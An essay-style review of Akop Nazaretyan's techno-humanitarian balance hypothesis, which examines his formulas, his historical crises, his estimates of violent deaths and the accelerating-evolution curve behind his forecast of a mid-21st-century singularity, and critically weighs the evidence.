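# Akop Nazaretyan's techno-humanitarian balance hypothesis and his forecast of a mid-21st-century singularity

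## Nazaretyan's Mega-history and the balance hypothesis

The Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan proposed the techno-humanitarian balance hypothesis to explain why some societies survive their own technology while others destroy themselves with it. He held that a society's members need stronger restraints on violence and waste as its tools and weapons become more powerful, and that societies whose restraints lagged too far behind have tended to disappear. He later joined this idea to a curve of accelerating evolution that rises towards infinity around the middle of the 21st century, and forecast that humanity would then collapse, stall or pass into a cosmic stage of its history.

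Nazaretyan died on 15 February 2019, aged seventy. His friend the physicist Alexander Panov (2019), in *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* ("A. P. Nazaretyan and Universal Evolution"), recalled that he trained and first worked as a psychologist, and that he came to cosmology by asking how nature could have produced the human mind when, under the second law of thermodynamics, everything tends towards disorder. According to *Nonlinear Personality*, an obituary from Samara by Ionesov, Akopov and colleagues, he went on to a senior research post at the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow, where he headed the Center for Mega-History and System Forecasting, and he edited a journal of historical psychology. His publisher's author page, *Nazaretyan, Akop P*, credits him with over 300 publications.

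Panov found the first version of the balance idea in Nazaretyan's 1991 book *Intelligence in the Universe*, where Nazaretyan called it the "law of evolutionary correlations". He later set it out at length in *Нелинейное будущее* (*Nonlinear Future*), published in 2013 and 2014, with a revised third edition of 512 pages in January 2015. Part I covers the past, starting at Olduvai Gorge, the Tanzanian site of very early stone tools, then moving forward to Silicon Valley before going back to the Big Bang. Part II covers the forecast for the 21st century and ends with ideology, religion and the meaning of life, because Nazaretyan thought the survival of civilisation would depend on them.

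### History seen from very far away

Nazaretyan used the names Mega-history and Universal History for what English-speaking historians call Big History, the study of the cosmos, life and society as one evolutionary process. He disagreed with writers such as Nikolai Danilevsky and Oswald Spengler, who held that humankind as a whole had no history, only separate civilisations that rise and decay. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), he answered them by comparing ways of viewing history to camera lenses. A wide-angle lens shows cycles and no direction, while a telephoto lens, which sets societies many thousands of years apart side by side, reveals long trends that no single society displays.

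Nazaretyan counted six trends: growth in world population, technological power, the complexity of social organisation and the information capacity of the human mind; improvement in cultural regulation, meaning the values, norms and habits of mind that restrain destructive behaviour; and the growing weight of "virtual realities", the ideas, images and doctrines through which people act on the world. His papers of the 2000s list only five, as he added the virtual trend later. By his own account, only population, technology and organisation can be readily expressed in figures. The other three, including the cultural regulation on which the whole balance theory rests, need special arguments.

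To explain these trends, Nazaretyan turned to synergetics, the Russian and German name for the theory of self-organising systems far from equilibrium. A living thing is such a system. It must keep drawing energy from its surroundings to stop its improbable form from decaying, and it maintains its own order by creating disorder outside. It expands while resources are plentiful, but eventually it uses them up and causes its own crisis. When the system is a human society, Nazaretyan called this an anthropogenic crisis. A society that cannot move elsewhere either degrades to something simpler or finds a more elaborate way of staying alive.

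In *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* (2005), Nazaretyan complained that most Western authors in the field still thought in terms of equilibrium and counted only matter and energy, and so saw no role for psychology. He argued that a system that must struggle for energy needs to anticipate events. On this view, minds play an active part in evolution, and better minds make it possible to control larger flows of energy.

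Nazaretyan saw progress as a means of self-preservation. He rejected the idea that history moves "from the worse to the better" or towards a goal. People under threat adopt whatever helps them survive, and in retrospect the series of successes looks like an ascent. According to Panov, he insisted that every such step was the least of the available evils and had drawbacks. Each solution also leads to the next crisis, because a more complex society puts more pressure on its surroundings. The solution comes from some marginal group or practice that already existed but was useless or mildly harmful under the old conditions. Nazaretyan called this the rule of redundant variety.

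### From Lorenz's predators to a law of history

The balance theory starts from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that the more dangerous a species' natural weapons, the stronger its inhibition against killing its own kind. Wolves and lions need this inhibition, but Lorenz thought humans never acquired much of it because they descend from the poorly armed Australopithecus. In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, Nazaretyan (2009) builds on this observation but adds that lions still kill one another more often than humans do, relative to their numbers. He finds this remarkable because humans live far more densely than lions, and a stone kills an unprotected human more easily than teeth get through a lion's pelt. He concludes that something other than instinct must keep people from killing one another.

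That is a fair inference, but the lion example also weakens his original analogy. If a species with a strong inhibition can kill at a high rate, researchers cannot infer the strength of the inhibition from the death rate and have to measure it some other way.

In his account, stone tools permanently broke the animal balance. The makers of the first choppers could kill far more easily than their instincts allowed for, and he writes in the 2017 paper that *Homo habilis* at Olduvai used them to crush one another's skulls. Killing within the group rose to a level that the group could not survive, which he suggests is why so few of the many populations on the border between animal and human crossed it. He supposes that those that did cross owed it to a kind of collective neurosis. Anxious, suggestible individuals came to dread the dead and their revenge, and this dread both restrained killing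 inside the group and prompted care for the disabled. He cites archaeological evidence of such care in the early Paleolithic, which supports his explanation only weakly. Bones can show that somebody looked after an injured companion, but the motive could as easily have been attachment as fear of ghosts.

The later argument does not depend on the ghosts. What Nazaretyan carries forward is the claim that, from the first tools on, human beings have had no natural safeguard proportionate to their weapons and have lived by artificial ones. From this he draws two statements, which he separates in the 2017 paper although elsewhere he lets them run together:

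- The *law* of techno-humanitarian balance is a regularity that he believes he observes in the record: the more powerful a society's production and war technologies, the more advanced the restraint on behaviour it needs in order to preserve itself.
- The *hypothesis* is an explanation. Throughout history and prehistory this requirement has worked as a selection mechanism, removing societies that could not adapt to the power of their own tools.

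One could accept the law but doubt the hypothesis. Powerful societies may need more restraint but acquire it through foresight, through imitation, or because rich people have more to lose, with few unrestrained societies dying out.

In his memorial, Panov defines the law as saying that cultural restraints are pulled up to the level of technology and evolve alongside it. This is a much stronger claim than Nazaretyan's conditional one, because a society may need restraint and never develop it. Panov also says that human civilisation will last only as long as the law holds globally, which implies that, unlike a law of physics, it could stop holding. Nazaretyan's conditional wording is safer because it states a requirement and the penalty for failing to meet it, without claiming that any society will meet it.

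### The formulas

Nazaretyan put the idea in symbols. Let *R* stand for the quality of cultural regulation and *T* for technological potential, the power of a society's production and war technologies. Internal sustainability, the capacity to avoid catastrophes of one's own making, is then

$$S_i = \frac{f_1(R)}{f_2(T)}$$

and external sustainability, the capacity to withstand shocks from nature and from other societies, is

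$$S_e = g(T\ldots)$$

where *g* rises with *T* and the dots leave room for other influences. *T* is always above zero, since a group with no technology is a herd, and biology governs it. The functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ convert restraint and power into comparable quantities. Nazaretyan did not say what they are.

An example shows how the formulas work. Its numbers and functions are invented, and the functions are the simplest possible: *f*₁(*R*) = *R*, *f*₂(*T*) = *T* and *g*(*T*) = *T*.

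| Stage (invented numbers) | T | R | Internal sustainability (R/T) | External sustainability (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology, old restraints | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Technology doubles | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Restraint weakens under euphoria | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Restraint catches up | 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 6 |

In the second row, the society is twice as safe from drought and invasion as it was, but half as safe from crises of its own making. Better granaries, dykes and weapons protect it against the weather and its neighbours, and Nazaretyan cites tables of natural disasters in which technically advanced countries suffer more economic damage but fewer deaths. The same equipment also increases the harm that a panicking crowd or a foolish ruler can do, which makes a powerful society, in his phrase, less "fool-proof". Over the long run, a growing share of crises should therefore be self-inflicted.

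Nazaretyan expected a society with a very high ratio of restraint to power to be stable to the point of stagnation, and he gave Confucian China as the textbook case. Bands with very simple tools can survive with crude regulation.

How much restraint a new technology requires depends on the functions Nazaretyan left unspecified. In the table, if *T* doubles, *R* must also double to restore the old position. If the invented *f*₂ were the square of *T*, *R* would have to quadruple, and if it were the square root, *R* would have to rise by only about 41 per cent. These differences matter greatly for a civilisation whose weapons, by Nazaretyan's estimate, became a million times more powerful in the hundred years before the mid-20th century. The formula gives the direction of the danger but not its size. It also doesn't specify a level of internal sustainability below which a society fails.

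### What happens in people's heads

As a psychologist, Nazaretyan was most interested in the third row of the table. He thought that when technology moves ahead of restraint, restraint usually falls rather than holding steady, just when it is most needed.

The process starts when a new tool gives people access to land, game or enemies that were out of reach before, and expansion succeeds for a while. Needs grow as fast as they are met, so success brings no contentment. People begin to feel that they can do anything and that anything is allowed, and resources seem inexhaustible. Each victory makes people impatient for another, and the public comes to want "small victorious wars" against opponents who will put up moderate resistance. Conquest becomes an end in itself. Nazaretyan called this mood catastrophophilia, a word he borrowed from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, and pointed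 to the photographs from August 1914 of happy crowds filling the streets of Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris after the declaration of war.

As a goal comes near, motivation rises and thinking suffers. By the Yerkes–Dodson law from experimental psychology, strong motivation helps with simple tasks but, beyond a certain point, impairs performance on complicated ones, such as holding a technically powerful society together. Nazaretyan also relied on the psycho-semantic experiments of his colleague Viktor Petrenko, which measure cognitive complexity, the number of independent dimensions along which a person sorts and judges things. This number drops under emotional tension, so problems look simple just as they are becoming harder, and decisions become impulsive. Because Nazaretyan counted cognitive complexity as a component of *R*, the numerator of his formula shrinks while the denominator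 grows.

Eventually expansion reaches a limit. Nazaretyan explained what follows using a theory from the American scholar James C. Davies, who found that revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement in living standards and freedoms. When the improvement stops, often because the population has grown or because a war expected to be small and victorious turned out to be neither, expectations keep rising. People feel humiliated by the gap between their expectations and their circumstances, look for someone to blame, and turn the aggression they can no longer direct abroad against targets within their own society.

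In a one-page summary of his theory in *Technology and Psychology*, Nazaretyan called the whole complex the "*Homo prae-crisimos* syndrome". He claimed that an observer can diagnose a coming crisis from the psychological symptoms while economic and political indicators still point to prosperity. He thought he saw the symptoms after the Cold War, judging that decisions were poorer and propaganda cruder in the 1990s than in the decades before.

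This part of the theory comes closest to being testable, since historians could in principle record a public mood before anyone knows the outcome. Nazaretyan instead picked episodes that ended in crisis and found euphoria beforehand. A proper test would also have to count the euphoric decades that didn't end in crisis. His application of laboratory findings to societies also needs more defence than he gave it. Petrenko's and the Yerkes–Dodson results concern individuals performing a task, whereas states decide through cabinets, courts, budgets and delays, some of which exist to stop one excited person from settling the matter. Whether such arrangements damp or amplify a public mood will differ from case to case.

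### Is the theory circular?

On Nazaretyan's theory, a society that acquires iron weapons and collapses had cultural regulation that was too weak, while a neighbour that acquires the same weapons and flourishes must have strengthened its regulation. If the only evidence about *R* is whether the society survived, both explanations are true by definition, and no history could count against the theory. A defender could also adjust the undefined functions afterwards to fit any awkward case.

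Nazaretyan answered this in the 2009 paper by proposing to build *R* from at least three measurable things: the complexity of a society's organisation, the information complexity of its culture, and the average cognitive complexity of its members. Anthropologists were already working on procedures for measuring the first two, and Petrenko's experiments dealt with the third. He meant to estimate internal sustainability, the other side of the equation, from the number of catastrophes relative to population. (It must be the inverse of that number, though he does not say so, or the most catastrophe-prone society would score as the most sustainable.) If *R*, *T* and the catastrophes were each measured separately, evidence could contradict the theory, so it would no longer be circular.

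So the objection is not fatal in principle, but Nazaretyan left the work undone. The 2009 paper describes the indices and functions as still "under consideration" and gives no value of *R* for any society. Eight years later he printed the same equation as "an initial and rough guide". Petrenko's method needs living subjects, so researchers would have to guess the most changeable part of *R* for the Assyrians or Ice Age hunters from texts and objects.

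A deeper problem with the proposed ingredients is that complexity is not the same as restraint. A modern army, for example, is deadly because of its complexity. Two of the three ingredients also closely resemble organisational complexity and the information capacity of the mind, which Nazaretyan lists separately from cultural regulation and which tend to grow along with technology. An index made from them would rise with *T* almost automatically, so it would appear to show a balance between power and restraint without measuring restraint. A better index would directly measure what a society's laws and customs forbid, how often people break them, and whether its leaders hold back from using weapons they possess.

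The historian David Christian, who coined the name Big History, had a different worry. In a tribute on the memorial page *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019), he wrote that it took him many years to understand the balance idea, and that he "always pressed him on the evolutionary mechanisms involved". Selection needs a population of competing units that vary and pass on their traits. Bands and early states fit that description fairly well, and Nazaretyan allowed that from the Neolithic on a way of life could spread by conversion, without the people who practised it killing off everyone else. But he also applied the law to a single planetary civilisation, which has no competitors on Earth for selection to act on. The survival of past societies that learned restraint does not guarantee that this one will learn it in time. Nazaretyan did not claim that it did, and Panov recalls his view that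 nobody guarantees humanity a cosmic future.

*The Techno-Humanitarian Balance and Modernity* (2020), by the Kyiv philosophers Alieksieieva and Bogachevska, compares Nazaretyan's model with one drawn from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of transhumanism and existential risk. They read Bostrom and other transhumanists as treating technology as a part of human nature that extends its presence in life. They read Nazaretyan as starting from the opposite premise, that humans and technology differ in origin, so people must adapt to an alien environment and build restraints against it. After what they describe as a test of both models, they prefer Bostrom's because, they argue, it captures the shared, dynamic nature of humans and technology.

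The comparison is a weak test of the balance hypothesis because it concerns what technology is, while the hypothesis concerns what happens to societies whose power outruns their restraint. Technology could be natural to humans, and a society might still destroy itself with it. The reading of Nazaretyan is also doubtful. In his account, tools came before anything recognisably human and shaped the minds of those who survived them, so technology is hardly foreign to human nature. He did hold that instinct failed to keep up with tools, but a follower of Bostrom could agree with that without conceding anything.

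Nazaretyan had no measurement of *R*, so he looked for consequences of his hypothesis that he could check without one. If restraint has kept pace with power, the share of people who die by deliberate violence should not have risen over the millennia, even though weapons have become deadlier and people live closer together. This prediction can be tested against data on violent deaths.

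## Evidence from historical crises and counts of violent deaths

Nazaretyan tested his hypothesis against both historical crises and death counts. He held that humanity had passed through a few crises of its own making that mattered for the whole species, and that each ended in a "revolution" in which people developed enough restraint to match the power of their tools. His 2009 paper lists seven, several of which reappear in the curve behind his forecast. The seventh has a question mark because its outcome is not yet known.

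| Revolution | Technology | Crisis | Cultural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleolithic, 2.5–1.2 million years ago | First stone choppers | Killing within the group | Fear of the dead, care for the disabled |
| Upper Paleolithic, 40,000–35,000 years ago | Unclear, perhaps burning of vegetation | Decline of Neanderthal culture | Fuller speech, cave pictures |
| Neolithic, 10th–8th millennia BC | Spear-throwers, bows, traps | Overhunting, war between tribes | Farming, tribute in place of extermination |
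| Urban, 5th–3rd millennia BC | Bronze tools | Population growth, fights over fertile land | Cities, irrigation, writing, first laws |
| Axial, mid-1st millennium BC | Iron weapons | Mass slaughter in battle | Universal ethics, conscience, political persuasion |
| Industrial, 18th–19th centuries AD | Improved farming, firearms | Deforestation, epidemics and wars in Europe | Humanism, education, equal rights, industry |
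| Information (?), from the mid-20th century | Nuclear weapons, polluting industry | Danger of global self-destruction | Unfinished: nuclear restraint, environmental agreements |

For the Upper Paleolithic revolution, Nazaretyan had no direct evidence of a crisis. He reasoned that the Neanderthals had held their own against early modern humans for 150,000 years, so their culture must have been in deep crisis when it gave way. He inferred this crisis from the theory that is meant to explain it, so the case should not count as evidence for the theory.

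### Iron and the Axial Age

The philosopher Karl Jaspers coined the term Axial Age for the centuries around 500 BC, when new religious and philosophical teachings appeared in Greece, Persia, Judea, India and China. He could not explain why they arose at nearly the same time in places with so little contact, but Nazaretyan thought the explanation was iron.

Bronze weapons were expensive, heavy and fragile, so Bronze Age rulers fought with small forces of very strong professionals. Because these men were hard to replace, commanders spared their own troops, killed as many enemies as they could, and usually executed captives. Iron production appeared in the Middle East, Transcaucasia and the eastern Mediterranean in the 12th and 11th centuries BC. Iron weapons were cheaper, lighter and tougher, so a state could now arm all its men. Nazaretyan argues that rulers kept the old habits while commanding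 much larger armies. In carved reports to their gods, they described in sadistic detail the towns they had burned and the enemies they had killed. Men died so fast that the most advanced states were in danger.

In his account, the new ethics was a response to this danger. Prophets and philosophers taught universal ideas of good and evil, and conscience partly replaced fear of the gods. Aeschylus's tragedy *The Persians* showed a war from the enemy's side. Generals began to judge a campaign by whether it achieved its purpose, which made spying and propaganda more valuable. When Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, he proclaimed that his army had come to defend the Babylonians, their gods and their priests from their bad king, Nabonidus. Nazaretyan calls this a "brilliant trick" and says it soon spread to southern Europe, India and China. The example fits his theory even if Cyrus was insincere,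 because taking a city by deception kills fewer people than storming it.

Some of this holds up well. Assyrian kings of the 9th century BC boasted of flaying and impaling their enemies. In the 3rd century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka published the number killed in his conquest of Kalinga with remorse, which is the change of attitude Nazaretyan describes. But the boasting is older than iron weapons. Rimush of Akkad, in the 23rd century BC, left inscriptions counting the tens of thousands he had killed or captured. Cyrus's manifesto also had precedents. The clay cylinder that carries it follows the pattern of older Mesopotamian royal inscriptions, and Assyrian conquerors of Babylon had already said the city's chief god had chosen them.

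China fits the theory worst. Confucius died in 479 BC, before iron weapons were common there, and the bloodiest wars of ancient China came after him. In the 4th century BC the state of Qin began promoting soldiers by the number of enemy heads they took, a measure of success that Nazaretyan says people abandoned in the Axial Age. Qin then conquered all its rivals. A defender could reply that the Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years of unifying China and that the Han dynasty, which lasted four centuries, adopted Confucian teaching. That reply has some force, but it also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the end date the historian chooses.

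### The hunters' crisis

The Neolithic case follows the same pattern. Nazaretyan describes late Ice Age hunters who killed the healthiest animals and far more of them than they could eat. He cites as evidence Siberian dwellings that each contained the bones of 30 to 40 adult mammoths. By then the world held 4 to 7 million people, and since each forager needed 10 to 20 square kilometres, there was little room for more. Game ran out, tribes fought over what remained, and the population of the middle latitudes fell to a fraction of its former size. Some tribes then took up farming, which requires foresight because farmers must bury edible grain and feed animals they could eat. Warriors learned that they gained more by protecting farmers and living off their surplus than by killing them.

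Nazaretyan wrote that the overhunting explanation of the great extinctions "hardly has an alternative". This goes too far, although the evidence for a large human role has grown since 2009. Large animals had survived many earlier climate swings, and the losses were heaviest where people arrived late, in Australia and the Americas. Many researchers now regard humans as the main cause worldwide, while others find that changes in climate and vegetation better match the timing in North America and the Arctic. His figure of up to 90 per cent of big animals lost is about right for Australia, but the worldwide loss was closer to two-thirds of large mammal genera. As further evidence, he said that mammoths survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until people arrived, but the earliest known human traces there are a few centuries younger than the last mammoths.

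Even if hunters killed off the mammoths, the claim that their extinction led to farming needs its own evidence, and the Australian case counts against it. Nazaretyan says in one paper both that Australia's big animals died out after people came and that its inhabitants never reached the Upper Paleolithic crisis. A continent could therefore lose its largest animals without either the crisis or the revolution that he expected to follow.

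Later genetic work has also overturned one of Nazaretyan's supporting claims. Following the geneticist Bryan Sykes, he believed that most Europeans descend from local hunters who took up farming. He concluded that, for the first time in history, a progressive idea had spread by persuasion instead of by the removal of people who held the old one. Ancient DNA has shown that farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe in large numbers and supplied most of the ancestry of its early farming populations. In Britain, they almost completely replaced the foragers.

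### The Khmer hunters and the Thirty Years' War

Nazaretyan expected the effects of imbalance to be easiest to see where a modern weapon reaches people with much older habits. In the 2009 paper, a Paleolithic "Mountain Khmer tribe" obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War, exterminated the local animals and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. In *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics* (Nazaretyan, 2014), the hunters destroy the game, leave their homes and "practically" degrade, with no mention of them shooting one another. Neither version gives the tribe's name, a place or a date.

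The story is also doubtful for other reasons. Mountain Khmer, or Khmer Loeu, is a general name for the highland peoples of Cambodia. They were farmers who used iron tools, and their descendants still live there. American bombing and the Khmer Rouge drove many people from those hills, so an empty village would not show that its inhabitants had destroyed themselves with carbines.

New Zealand is a much better documented case. Between about 1810 and 1840, Māori tribes that had bought muskets from European traders killed perhaps 20,000 people in a population of 100,000 or slightly more. The fighting died down as rival tribes also acquired muskets and as Christianity spread. This supports Nazaretyan's claim that a new weapon can overwhelm old restraints, but it doesn't show whether new values or a balance of arms ended the killing.

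Nazaretyan wrongly claims that the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 killed 80 to 90 per cent of adult men in Central Europe. The historian Peter Wilson estimates that the Holy Roman Empire lost about a fifth of its people. Older estimates are a third or more, and some districts lost over half. Adult men make up roughly a quarter of a population, so under Nazaretyan's figure the deaths of men alone would account for Wilson's entire toll, although plague and hunger caused most of the deaths and also killed women and children. Nazaretyan also credits the peace of 1648 with protecting Europe from the bloodiest religious "or quasi-religious" wars for two and a half centuries. The Napoleonic Wars, which killed several million people, fall within that period.

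Correcting these facts does not refute the theory, since the war was terrible even at a fifth. A larger problem is that Nazaretyan does not list the societies he left out. He asserts that most past societies destroyed themselves and that invaders and epidemics merely finished them off, but he gives no count. Cases chosen because they ended in collapse or renewal can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest how it works. To learn how often it operates, a historian would have to list every society that adopted iron or firearms within a given period, judge each one's restraints from evidence earlier than the outcome, and only then look at what happened.

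### The Bloodshed Ratio

The death counts were meant to escape this problem by covering everybody. By one estimate that Nazaretyan cites, the energy people can release at will grew by twelve or thirteen orders of magnitude between the stone axe and the nuclear warhead. To check whether killing had grown with it, he defined the Bloodshed Ratio as the number of deliberate killings in a period divided by the population of that period. For a whole century the formula is

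$$BR = \frac{wv + rv + ev}{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}$$

where *wv*, *rv* and *ev* are the victims of war, political repression and everyday violence, and the three *p*'s are the world population at the start, middle and end of the century.

For the 20th century, Nazaretyan puts the war dead at 100 to 120 million, including indirect victims, and the summed populations at about 10.1 billion. The deaths are therefore 0.99 to 1.19 per cent of the summed populations, which he gives as "about 1%". Nazaretyan's parallel article in *Technology, psychology, and crises* uses 10.5 billion, which hardly changes the result.

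He then says that all deliberate killing together took up to 4 or 5 per cent, which would mean 400 to 500 million deaths. This does not fit his statement that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers, since three equal parts of 100 to 120 million make 300 to 360 million deaths, or 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. In the 2014 article he says instead that everyday killings always made up the "lion's share", which would allow a higher total but contradicts his claim of equal numbers. Even the lower total looks too high. It requires at least a million everyday murders a year in a world that averaged about 3.4 billion people, a rate of roughly 30 per 100,000. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2000 works out at less than 9 per 100,000.

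Nazaretyan's comparison of the 19th and 20th centuries is just as unstable. In 2009 he counted 35 million war dead among 3 billion people in the 19th century, about the same share as in the 20th. In 2017 he cited Chinese historians for 60 to 100 million deaths in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone, and concluded that the 19th century was several times bloodier relative to population. Whether war became less deadly between the two best-documented centuries therefore depends largely on one disputed death toll, most of it from famine and disease.

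The denominator also favours his conclusion. It treats a century as three generations, which undercounts people where many die young. In a stable population with 40 births a year per 1,000 people, there are four births in a century for every person alive at the start. Five people therefore live during the century for each person alive at its start, while the formula assumes three. For the 20th century, the formula gives 10 billion, close to the true number of about 11 billion. If the formula is used to measure the share of people who died by violence, it overstates that share for premodern centuries by about half, relative to the 20th.

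Nazaretyan accepted that the data were poor. In these papers he gives no totals for earlier centuries, only the judgement that the ratio was higher from the 14th to the 17th and a range of 1 to 5 per cent for deaths in war. He put more weight on comparisons between distant eras. He wrote that the difference between the Paleolithic and today reaches orders of magnitude, so the errors can provisionally be ignored. His evidence for this comes mainly from anthropologists. Jared Diamond found that murder was a leading cause of death in bands and tribes, and Geoffrey Blainey found that the Soviet Union was the only country in the Second World War to lose a larger share of its people than Aboriginal groups usually lost in their wars.

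### Has violence really declined?

The best evidence for a long decline in violence comes from European homicide records, which Nazaretyan hardly uses in his papers. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found from court and coroners' records that homicide in western Europe fell from about 20–40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the 20th century. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this decline part of a much wider argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which Nazaretyan cited as confirmation of his own results.

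Archaeologists and anthropologists dispute the prehistoric end of the trend. Pinker's sample of prehistoric sites gives an average of about 15 per cent of deaths by violence. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that the sample included many sites known for exceptional violence, while many early cemeteries contain no sign of killing. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg found that most killings among mobile foragers resulted from personal quarrels rather than war. Their finding matters less for Nazaretyan, whose ratio counts quarrels too. A study by José María Gómez and colleagues is harder to reconcile with his hypothesis. From the rates at which related mammals kill their own kind, they inferred that about 2 per cent of deaths among the earliest humans were violent, and they found much higher levels in some later societies. If that is right, violence rose before it fell, and Nazaretyan's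 own figure of 4 to 5 per cent for the 20th century is higher than the rate among the earliest humans.

Population size causes a different difficulty. A raid that kills five people in a village of a hundred takes 5 per cent of them. No ordinary war could do that to a country of a hundred million, because a large country sends a much smaller share of its people to fight. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that the share of a population killed in war falls as the population grows, in both states and small societies. Rahul Oka and colleagues found the same kind of scaling for army size and casualty numbers. Pinker defends using shares rather than raw totals because they express a person's risk of being killed. That is a good reason to care about the decline, whatever its source. But if group size is enough to produce the decline, it can be explained without supposing that people became more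 restrained.

The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb challenged the trend by studying wars of the past two thousand years. They found that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The average of past wars therefore understates the true risk, which they estimated to be at least three times higher. Very large wars are also so far apart that several quiet decades are little evidence that the risk has fallen. The Second World War alone accounts for about half of Nazaretyan's war dead for the 20th century. A single different decision in the 1930s might therefore have halved his ratio, and a nuclear war in 1962 could have multiplied it.

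Pinker replied to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism that he had discussed the statistics of rare, huge wars at length, had never claimed that another was impossible, and had documented declines in many kinds of violence besides war. The reply is fair on murder. On war, Aaron Clauset later calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern. Nazaretyan's *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018) cites Taleb's essay when discussing whether a new world war was coming, but does not answer its challenge to his own figures.

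### The record since 2000

Nazaretyan believed that the first decade of this century was the least violent in history. In the 2017 paper he puts all violent deaths at about 500,000 a year in a world of nearly 7 billion people, fewer than the number of suicides. He names the World Health Organization's 2002 report as one of his sources, but according to CBS News, that report counted 520,000 murders and 310,000 war deaths in 2000. The total of 830,000 is slightly more than the 815,000 suicides it counted. His figure fits the end of the decade better, since the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counted 468,000 homicides in 2010.

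He thought that matters had worsened since 2011, and he was right about organised violence. It killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's conflict data programme (*UCDP*, 2026), which most researchers use. In the mid-2000s, the programme's yearly totals were in the tens of thousands. For 2025, UCDP counted 65 conflicts involving a state, the most since its records begin in 1946, including eight between states, up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than in any year since 1994, largely because of massacres at El Fasher in Sudan. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo survey based on UCDP data, puts the year's total above 255,000.

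More people still die by homicide than in war. UNODC's 2023 global study counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The main figures can be compared as yearly rates, although their definitions differ, particularly on indirect deaths.

| Deaths counted | Per year | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20th century, war only (Nazaretyan's figures) | 1.0–1.2 million | 30–36 |
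| 20th century, all killing at 4–5% | 4–5 million | 120–150 |
| 2000, murder and war | 830,000 | 14 |
| 2000–2010, all killing (Nazaretyan's figure) | 500,000 | 7 |
| Homicide in 2021 plus organised violence in 2025 | 700,000 | 9 |

Violent deaths have risen since the decade that Nazaretyan considered the least violent in history, but the rise is small compared with the 20th century's average. The evidence supports his diagnosis of the public mood less well. He saw symptoms of a coming crisis in the United States from the late 1990s, yet that decade came afterward. He never said how long after such symptoms violence should increase, so the later rise cannot settle whether his diagnosis was right.

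### What a decline would prove

Nazaretyan reasoned that since weapons and crowding had increased while killing had not, "a certain cultural factor" must have offset them. Other changes may also have limited killing. Courts and police took over punishing wrongs that families used to avenge. Trade gave people a reason not to kill their neighbours, and surgeons now save many victims who would once have died of their wounds. Fear of retaliation may explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whatever its leaders' values. The abstract of *Technology, psychology, and crises* even lists economic development among the mechanisms that held violence down.

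He could count all of these as cultural regulation, which would be reasonable for courts and treaties. But if the term also covers hospitals, wealth and fear of a counter-attack, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that something reduced the killing. To support the narrower claim, researchers would need to show that norms changed before violence fell, and that violence fell less where norms stayed the same but wealth, policing and medicine improved equally.

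The European murder figures also fit his law better than his hypothesis of selection. Murder rates in England and the Netherlands fell sharply over five centuries, yet neither society disappeared or was replaced by a more peaceful one. Selection between societies does not explain how their inhabitants changed the way they lived.

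## The curve of accelerating evolution and the date it predicts

The balance hypothesis does not give a date for the danger it describes. Nazaretyan took his date from a curve fitted to the speed of evolution. If the major turning points of life and history have come at regularly shrinking intervals, those intervals should shrink to zero at a calculable date. This date is called the singularity, and the fitted curve goes to infinity there.

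In the 2017 paper, Nazaretyan credits three people with discovering the curve independently, from different sources and with different mathematics. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks proposed in 1996 that life and technology speed up by a factor of about three from one great wave to the next, because the output of each stage becomes the input of the next. Panov compiled a list of turning points and calculated where it led. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published a similar chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which popularized the word "singularity". Nazaretyan called the near-vertical end of the curve the Snooks–Panov vertical.

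### From intervals to a date

*Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) starts its list with the origin of life 4 billion years ago. The list continues through the oxygen crisis (1.5 billion), the Cambrian explosion of animal forms (570 million), the rise of the reptiles (235 million), the mammals (66 million) and the apes (24 million), followed by the first hominids, stone tools and fire. Much of the recent part of the list corresponds to Nazaretyan's seven revolutions. Panov calls these events phase transitions, points at which the biosphere or society reorganises at a new level of complexity.

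To turn the list into a curve, one divides 1 by the number of years from each event to the next. The 115 years between the spread of steam power and the information revolution, for example, give a rate of 1/115, or 0.0087 transitions a year. Andrey Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, plotted these rates and looked for the curve that fitted them best. It had the form

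$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

where *y* is the rate at time *t*, *t\** is the singularity and *C* is a constant. For Panov's list he found *C* ≈ 1.9 and *t\** = 2027. The table compares the intervals in the recent part of the list with those from the formula, using the middle of the range where Panov gives one.

| Turning point | Date used | Years to the next | Transitions per year | Years by the formula |
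|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8500 BC | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 5,500 |
| Cities and writing | 3500 BC | 2,850 | 0.00035 | 2,900 |
| Axial Age | 650 BC | 1,160 | 0.0009 | 1,400 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 515 | 985 | 0.001 | 800 |
| Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 335 | 0.003 | 280 |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | 0.024 | 41 |
| End of the communist bloc | 1991 | none listed | – | 19 |

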